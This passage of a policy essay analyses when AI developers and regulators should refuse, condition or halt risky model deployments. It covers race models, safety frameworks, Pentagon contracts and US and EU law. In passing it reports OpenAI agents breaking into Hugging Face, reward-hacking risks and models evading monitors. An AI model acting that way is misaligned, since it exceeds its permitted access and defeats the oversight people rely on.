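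Real disagreements are less informative than this, because developers use similar tests and some may be holding back for commercial reasons. The lone developer may also know something the others don't, perhaps because it has built a better safeguard. It could show them the evidence and see whether they change their minds. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend giving weight to the group's view, for instance by discussing the decision or taking a vote.

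When only one developer thinks a release is dangerous, refusing is less useful because its competitors will go ahead anyway. But if the developer is wrong, its refusal also does less harm to everyone except itself, because the public will still get something similar.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

One might expect rivals to slow down if a mistake could ruin them all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two rivals, which Tan imagines as states, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D, whoever deployed it. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

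deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI is safe, deployment costs $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion. Each will race for any prize above $125 billion. If the prize is worth $200 billion, the winner will lose $140 billion on average and the loser $200 billion. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather win than come second.

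Tan calls this range of prizes the "suicide region" because rivals race even though winning has a negative expected value. In the example, it runs from $125 billion to $375 billion. A worse catastrophe (a larger D) widens the region by raising the top of the range while leaving the bottom unchanged.

Tan's result is a special case of the replacement formula in which the rival is certain to deploy and its AI is just as dangerous, so refusing prevents nothing. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that the rival would deploy, a developer would wait, because it would expect to lose $100 billion by waiting and $140 billion by racing. In this example, racing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival deploys is above 70 per cent.

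Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals who have not yet started racing can agree to hold back if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, the race has already started. Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. Leading developers now sell similar products at the same time, so Tan's model fits a final sprint to AGI better than an ordinary product release.

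A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose it believes that its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. By its own estimate, deploying first would reduce the expected losses from a catastrophe by $100 billion. That alone covers the cost of deployment, so it would go ahead even if the prize were worthless. If each rival believes it is the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. Tan treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, although the original curse requires only honest mistakes, not a belief in one's own superiority.

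#### How liability can slow the race

Liability changes the decision if only the deployer bears it, because it then appears in one payoff and not the other. If the deployer must pay L when its AI proves unsafe, the lowest prize worth racing for rises from I/π to:

(I + (1 − π)L) / π

In the example, a $500 billion liability raises the threshold from $125 billion to $250 billion, so the $200 billion prize is no longer worth racing for. When both rivals' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $625 billion. Raising the threshold that far would require a liability of $2 trillion, twice D, because a catastrophe hits both rivals. Giving the loser 40 per cent of the prize would also raise the threshold to $625 billion.

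Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, but points out that a smaller amount would still raise the threshold. The deployer would have to set the money aside beforehand because there might be nobody left to collect it after a disaster. Under Tan's proposal, the deployer would forfeit the money for going ahead without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This doesn't quite match the formula, in which the deployer pays only if the AI is unsafe.

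### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately but increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. That risk grew with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every further round.

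The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Results found this way need confirmation, because a search through enough data will find some patterns by chance.

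The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the researchers' fullest statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 to 1.9 in the baseline case.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one model. The effect was barely statistically significant in that model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates also suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

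The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant was in a race. It doesn't test Tan's model either, since an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

A developer's refusal could still lead competitors to refuse too. Players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it, and if companies behave the same way, one developer's caution makes a competitor less likely to take the deal it refused. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated which strategies would spread. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the private risk was low. Starting Unsafe and then responding to the opponent did best at moderate risk, and starting Safe and then responding did best at high risk. But players in the experiment could see each other's choices, whereas companies often can't see how careful their rivals are.

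### Rules that loosen when rivals go ahead

Some developers have written the replacement argument into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer 2025 framework, whether the company applies its own rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

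A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

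In its defence, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. The careful ones would also lose much of their influence over the industry and their access to the most advanced models, which they need for safety research. In that case, refusing would increase the harm. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. A company may also be more likely to keep a modest promise than one that could put it out of business.

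Critics can answer that the condition for pausing will rarely be met. Amodei himself says leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could nearly always say its lead was too small to pause. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint in June, using the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" for a promise to slow down only if every rival did the same.

These clauses can also weaken one another, because if every developer may loosen its rules when a rival does, a single careless company can lower standards across the industry. Pomona College's notes on Glover warn that people may use "it makes no difference" to rationalise terrible behaviour, and mention the option of keeping the idea secret. A company that publishes its safety policy can't do that, so its rivals can use the same argument.

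Limiting the marginal risk of each release can still let total risk grow when developers keep updating the baseline. Suppose each new release may raise the existing risk by up to a fifth, on the grounds that this is a small increase. After ten releases, the risk could be about six times as high without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed baseline would prevent this. OpenAI already uses one, the tools of 2021, when it decides which dangers to track.

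OpenAI and Anthropic have both sometimes held back work on their models without waiting for rivals to do the same. Infocom reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic's six-week training delay didn't depend on what its rivals did either. These decisions count against the view that developers will always use competition as an excuse to proceed, though a short pause is much easier to bear than an indefinite one.

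thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. His answer would show how much the replacement argument matters to him. Amodei has other reasons for continuing, including AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and a worldwide pause would not remove those.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If every developer kept to the same limit, none would take a deal that another had refused because of it. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his ideas for legislation.

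One proposal would require adequate safeguards at each capability threshold and limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to Infocom, its supporters argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI hopes that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage.

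Pachocki had explained how the limits might work in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* earlier that month. He uses log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better, for example with a method that replaces today's checks on a model's written reasoning. He does not say what the first limit should be.

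Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed work on shared measures, but found drawbacks in using log-perplexity as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his main example. OpenAI's o3 had a log-perplexity of 0.902 and scored 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

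This mismatch arises because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine measures including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. He and Pachocki disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

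Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would help but could be gamed. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

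They also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the research, could then advance very quickly. They would still support a limit if a reasonable third party judged whether companies kept to it. Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

A shared limit works only if it covers the companies that would otherwise step in. If the leading US developers signed and Chinese ones did not, the signatories could stay at the limit only until their Chinese rivals caught up. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Once it was gone, the signatories would again face the argument that a competitor will accept what they refuse.

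Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they don't reduce the reward for being first. Reliable monitoring would reassure two rivals while both were far from AGI. Once AGI was close, monitoring could make the race more dangerous, since a developer that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the reward. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits it describes and what role governments would have.

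## Which conditions can make a risky deal acceptable?

A developer with doubts about a deal can look for terms that would make it safe enough to sign, even if no shared limit binds its rivals. It can wait until it knows more about the model, or supply the model in a way that lets it reverse its decision later.

### What waiting and withdrawal are worth

Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing it brings a gain of $80 million if it is safe and a loss of $1,000 million if it is not. Both amounts cover everyone affected, including outsiders. Refusing brings no gain or loss in either case.

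| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −28 |
| Wait for a test, then release for good if the system passes | 0.9 × 80 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 10 | 52 |
| Release now, and withdraw the system if it proves unsafe | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 | 62 |
| Wait for the test and keep the ability to withdraw | 0.9 × 80 − 0.01 × 100 − 10 | 61 |

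The figure of −28 assumes that the developer learns nothing more before release and that nobody can limit the damage afterwards.

Waiting is worth $52 million because the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one, which cuts the chance of releasing an unsafe system from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The figure also assumes that the developer obeys the result, that the delay costs $10 million in all, and that the $80 million is still available afterwards. If the test caught only 38 per cent of unsafe systems, waiting would be no better than refusing. A developer that waited without testing anything and then released the system anyway would expect to lose $38 million. Real tests may well catch fewer than 90 per cent of unsafe systems, since dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) points out.

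Releasing now is worth 62 if withdrawal limits the loss to $100 million. Withdrawal can do that only if somebody notices the problem, the developer acts on it, and most of the harm still lies ahead. If withdrawal failed one time in nine, releasing now would be worth 52, the same as waiting. If it failed more than about 69 per cent of the time, refusing would be better than releasing now.

With a reliable way to withdraw, the test isn't quite worth running, because it costs $10 million and reduces the expected loss by only $9 million. Without one, the same test has a net benefit of $80 million for everyone combined. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974, writing about building on wild land, that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to take irreversible steps.

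### What the developer still controls after delivery

| Form of supply | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests and answers, within its privacy promises | The filters and the model | One account or the whole service |
| A copy on the customer's own or classified network | What the customer shares, or what cleared staff see on site | Future versions, if the customer installs them | Nothing without the customer's help |
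| Published weights | Almost nothing | Only the next model it publishes | Nothing |

Hosted access comes closest to the figure of 62. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a developer can switch off a hosted model everywhere, when it did so with Fable 5. But it had released the model only three days earlier, according to the dates in Harris and Cho, so few customers can have come to depend on it. After a year, hospitals and banks might have built their systems around it. Switching a model off also doesn't take back what users have already obtained from it, such as software flaws that an attacker has used it to find. And a developer may act too late even when it has full control, since OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

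A model on a classified network is much harder to withdraw. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model the department had installed. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* describes Anthropic as having more control, with classifiers in Claude Gov that could block or flag requests and Anthropic engineers on site who could monitor queries. Both accounts may be true if the classifiers ran inside the network and the engineers could not report back. The court's account deserves more weight because neither side disputed it and thezvi relied partly on private sources.

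Even a customer that wants to stop using a model may need months to do so, as the Pentagon expected it would. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

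If the customer in the example had only a 50% chance of shutting down an unsafe system in time, releasing now would be worth $17 million and testing first would be worth $56.5 million. A developer about to hand over a copy therefore has more reason to test than one that hosts the model itself.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take all its precautions before release, so the choice is between −28 and 52. The Pentagon has also signed with Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI, according to DW. An open model suits a military that fears losing its supplier, because the supplier can't withdraw it. That also means releasing one makes sense for a developer only if it would be content for anyone to use the model for anything.

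### Contract terms that can replace a refusal

A developer that gives up control of the model has to rely on the customer's promises. The developer can usually inspect, sue or cut off an ordinary company. But a state can keep its work secret and punish the developer, and its own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows.

A list of forbidden uses shows an honest customer where the limits are and gives the developer grounds to act if the customer crosses them. But if the use is secret, the developer may never find out about a violation.

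Vetting users keeps a model away from people likely to misuse it. Anthropic used it to limit access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI used it to limit access to Astra's hacking functions. A developer can check a bank's security team, but a government picks its own staff and may not reveal their names. Google already supplies Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web, and vetting each of them would be impractical.

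Under staged access, the customer starts with low-risk work and gets more access as the results come in. The Pentagon's deals went in stages. Four companies agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes, and the department later asked to run the models on classified networks. This gave Anthropic a natural point to refuse. But a state can classify the results of the first stage and rush the second. OpenAI began negotiating its classified deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday, according to thezvi. Altman called it "definitely rushed".

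An audit checks the customer's records against its promises. In secret work, the auditor needs a security clearance and can't publish the findings, so the public has to trust them without reading them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, complains of "minimal transparency" in military AI and notes that companies are taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technologies they profit from. An auditor independent of both sides would be better, although the government would still decide who gets a clearance. The contract also has to specify where the records are kept. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* advises suppliers to establish, before negotiating, where prompts, outputs and logs will be stored.

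Incident reporting lets a developer fix a fault before it happens again. In US defence contracts, the duty to report often falls on the supplier, for example when it holds sensitive government data. But MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance that gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice from the Pentagon that a model's output appears to break the rules on truthfulness or ideological neutrality. A developer could ask for a similar notice whenever its model misidentifies a target. The military might refuse, because the notice would reveal the operation.

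Suspension stops the service while the parties investigate, and termination ends the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the department broke the terms, "as with any contract". Under the standard rules for federal contracts, however, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that much of the reporting describes the AI deals as "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and give a supplier only the protections it negotiates. A supplier that stopped work and then lost in court could owe damages, and if it stopped in the middle of an operation, people could die.

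A ban on resale keeps the model with the customer the developer chose, but inside a government, a model can pass to another agency without a sale. Altman announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a change to the contract. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that outsiders could not tell whether the contract contained that promise. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a critic that she was not obliged to share the wording.

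Under an indemnity, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from legal claims. A customer that must cover the developer's losses has a reason to be careful, but only if outsiders can bring a claim. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and the victims of a secret operation may never learn which model the military used. US agencies also generally can't promise an open-ended indemnity without authority from Congress.

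### What is public about the Pentagon's terms

No company has published its full contract for classified work with the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI released extracts on 28 February and an amendment on 2 March. The Intercept then sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later changes. Only one document, dated 27 February, concerns OpenAI's classified work, and the government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

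Google confirmed its deal in April, but the terms are public mainly through The Information's reporting on the contract, which eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* relays. No text of xAI's contract is public. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports only that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

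| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
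| Safeguards | OpenAI says it controls them | Google reportedly must help adjust them on request | Not public |
| Form of supply | Cloud only, with cleared OpenAI staff involved | Access through an interface on classified networks | Classified systems; details not public |

The Pentagon said its May agreements with eight companies were for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That may be wrong, since Google's reported terms differ from OpenAI's.

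What OpenAI signed is also disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document containing a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the department looked into it.

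Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It had a fair reason, because commercial models sometimes refuse questions about explosives or weapons that a soldier needs answered. But OpenAI relies heavily on its model's ability to refuse, so it matters a lot whether the clause stayed in the final agreement.

### Should the limits be in the law, the contract or the system?

The best argument for a contract that simply follows the law is that elected lawmakers write the law, and it applies whichever supplier the Pentagon uses. But such a contract adds no protection where the law has gaps. OpenAI's weapons clause applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids nothing where there is no such requirement. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force,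 but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite it. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises this objection and also finds wide loopholes in the surveillance laws.

OpenAI says its agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent for reading "lawful purposes" as whatever is lawful when the customer acts. thezvi agrees with the critics about surveillance but sees a case for OpenAI on weapons, because the contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Even if OpenAI is right, the rule that its contract locks in is permissive.

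A contract can also prohibit uses that the law allows. OpenAI's March amendment rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Amodei gave a similar example of surveillance that the law may still allow. thezvi reports, again partly from private sources, that the Pentagon had insisted on analysing such data in its last talks with Anthropic. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI in writing much of what it had refused Anthropic days before.

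Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thinks the amendment is an improvement if the Pentagon applies it in good faith. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he also argues as an "evil" government lawyer might to get around it. The lawyer would say that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in US intelligence law, intercepting communications, so searching purchased records doesn't count. The lawyer would also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" must continue over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York would be allowed. A court might reject that argument because it would leave the words about purchased data with almost no effect. But the case would first have to reach a court, and the people in the database would not know about the search.

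Google's wording is weaker. The parties agree that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two purposes without appropriate human oversight. Contracts usually use "should" for an expectation and "shall" for a duty. The Pentagon could also judge its own oversight appropriate, and Anthropic's lawyers had objected to "as appropriate" in their own negotiations for much the same reason. Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google told Reuters, as ClearanceJobs reports, that providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. That position is reasonable for a company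 that wants officials to make these decisions, but it makes the exclusions depend on those officials.

Limits built into the system can work even when its use is secret, because a filter can block a request without anyone having to discover and prove a breach. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers, can verify that nobody crosses its red lines, and supplies no model with its guardrails off. It also argues that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those need software on the device. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought this distinction made no difference, because a model in the cloud could choose the targets while simpler software on a drone did the flying.

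Filters also miss some misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, as Harris and Cho note. A surveillance project can look like a series of ordinary database queries, none of them worth blocking on its own. OpenAI's cleared engineers might recognise the pattern, but under the February document their job is to help the military use the system, possibly at combat commands. Secrecy rules would also limit whom they could tell.

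The contract can also undermine the filters. thezvi reports that people involved believe a supplier that agrees to all lawful use may not legally design its system to refuse lawful requests. He isn't sure they are right. If they are, the supplier can filter out a lawful use only if the contract explicitly excludes it. Google reportedly must adjust its filters on request, which creates the same problem more directly.

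On the published evidence, OpenAI's terms offer considerably more protection than Google's, mainly on surveillance. Outsiders cannot assess xAI's terms. OpenAI claims its terms are also better than Anthropic's original contract. It may have more technical control than Anthropic had, but its written limits are narrower. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted its two exclusions to hold even where the government considered the use legal.

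### When no condition will do

In the example, releasing the system was worse than refusing when the developer had neither a good test nor a reliable way to withdraw. A real developer is in that position if testers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one and the worst harm would be done before anyone could react. For example, closing someone's account achieves very little after a model has given them a working recipe for a biological weapon.

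A condition also offers little protection if the customer can remove it on its own, by rewriting a policy, loosening a filter or retraining its copy of the model. For each term, the developer can ask who would notice a breach and who could stop it. If only the customer could do either, the term protects outsiders only as long as the customer chooses to keep it.

A developer that earns most of its money from one customer, or expects to be treated as the Pentagon treated Anthropic, is unlikely to suspend the service even if it notices a breach. Such a developer should assess the deal as if it could never withdraw, even if the model runs on its own servers.

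Testing and monitoring guard against accidents and against users who break the rules. They don't help when the harm is what the customer is paying for, as with a government that wants a model to compile files on its critics.

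## When should a regulator refuse or stop a deployment?

A developer may go ahead with a dangerous deployment because most of the harm would fall on other people, or because it expects a rival to take its place. A regulator can stop both the developer and its rivals. But regulators also make mistakes, either by blocking a safe system or by permitting a dangerous one.

### How likely must the danger be?

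Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, B the cost of blocking a safe system and D the cost of permitting a dangerous one. The expected costs of the regulator's two choices are:

blocking = (1 − p) × B

permitting = p × D

Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means:

p > B / (B + D)

If permitting a dangerous system does 50 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, a regulator should block any system whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Under this rule, it would block a system that was 97 per cent likely to be safe.

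A test can make the regulator's choice more precise. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test fails 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The table assigns a loss of 1 to each safe model blocked and a loss of 50 to each dangerous model permitted.

| Policy | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models permitted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
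| Block everything | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Block whatever fails the test | 98 | 2 | 198 |

The test cuts the loss by about four fifths, but only 18 of the 116 models it blocks are dangerous. Most developers the regulator turned away could therefore truthfully complain that their model was safe, even though the regulator chose the best policy.

The cut-off also depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. In the last section's example, with $80 million to gain and $1,000 million to lose, the cut-off is 80/1,080, or 7.4 per cent. If someone could switch the system off in time to limit the loss to $100 million, the cut-off would rise to 44 per cent. A regulator should therefore be much stricter about published weights, which can't be recalled, than about hosted access to the same model.

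Nobody knows B or D precisely for a frontier model, and pressures on officials may bias their estimates. Officials are pushed towards blocking too much because the victims of a dangerous product can identify the agency that allowed it, while people who would have benefited from a blocked product seldom know what they missed. Lobbying by developers pushes officials the other way.

### Approval before sale, or intervention afterwards?

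In the United States, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so the medicine stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. An aircraft manufacturer must likewise show that a new design meets safety standards. Companies can start selling most other consumer goods, such as toasters, without permission. The regulator must show that one of these products is dangerous before it can force a recall, so the product stays on sale if the evidence is unclear.

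The standard of proof implies a judgement about how bad it is to permit a dangerous system compared with blocking a safe one. A regulator that must show that a system is more likely than not to be dangerous can act only when the probability of danger is above 50 per cent, which would be the right cut-off if both errors were equally bad. If permitting a dangerous system is 50 times as bad, this standard wrongly keeps every system with a risk between 2 and 50 per cent on sale. A law can avoid this by requiring the regulator to prove instead that the risk is unreasonably high, which can be true of a 3 per cent risk.

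Deadlines also matter. When an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed US framework for AI for a similar weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

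Approval can also fail when the regulator relies on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019 for 20 months. The FAA needed the power to stop a product after sale as well as to check it beforehand.

A slow check would work badly for AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drug approval typically takes seven or eight years, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months. Even a 60-day review would have taken up about two fifths of those five months.

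Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends copying medicine by letting developers experiment freely but testing each model thoroughly before general release. This would limit the damage to research, but any check just before release would have missed the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### What European law allows

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can instead accept binding promises from the developer. It can also demand documents and evaluate the model. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $47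 billion, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

The Commission can intervene, but a developer doesn't need its approval before release. Because this power concerns access to the market, it is poorly suited to a model that a company only uses internally.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models comes closer to a rule against deploying them. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, with a margin for error. They may then develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

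Signing the code is voluntary, and each developer sets its own criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the code gives the Commission a basis for enforcement, because the Commission can compare what a developer did with the limits that developer had written down.

### Do American states forbid unreasonable risks?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own frameworks. The law doesn't forbid them to deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and they can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

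As thezvi points out, Anthropic wrote a separate legal framework to satisfy SB 53. The promises California can enforce may therefore be weaker than those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar clause, SB 1047, in 2024.

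Amodei describes Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation, like the other two states' laws. If that is right, none of the three states bans deployments that pose an unreasonable risk.

Developers fairly complained that the word "unreasonable" in the New York clause is vague. A company would learn what it meant only when a court ruled on a decision the company had already made. But without the clause, a developer can honestly disclose a serious danger, release the model anyway and still comply with the law.

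### The export controls of June 2026

No US law gives the government a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model. When the government wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used export controls, which usually limit sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of those laws against AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

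The order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. It covered foreign nationals inside as well as outside the United States, so even an American company might have needed permission for some of its staff.

According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the Commerce Department cited national security but never publicly explained its grounds. How the episode ended suggests that officials were worried about hacking. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as running and defending critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day with new filters against harmful cyber requests. Until the company had refined those filters, some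 ordinary coding tasks went to the older Opus 4.8.

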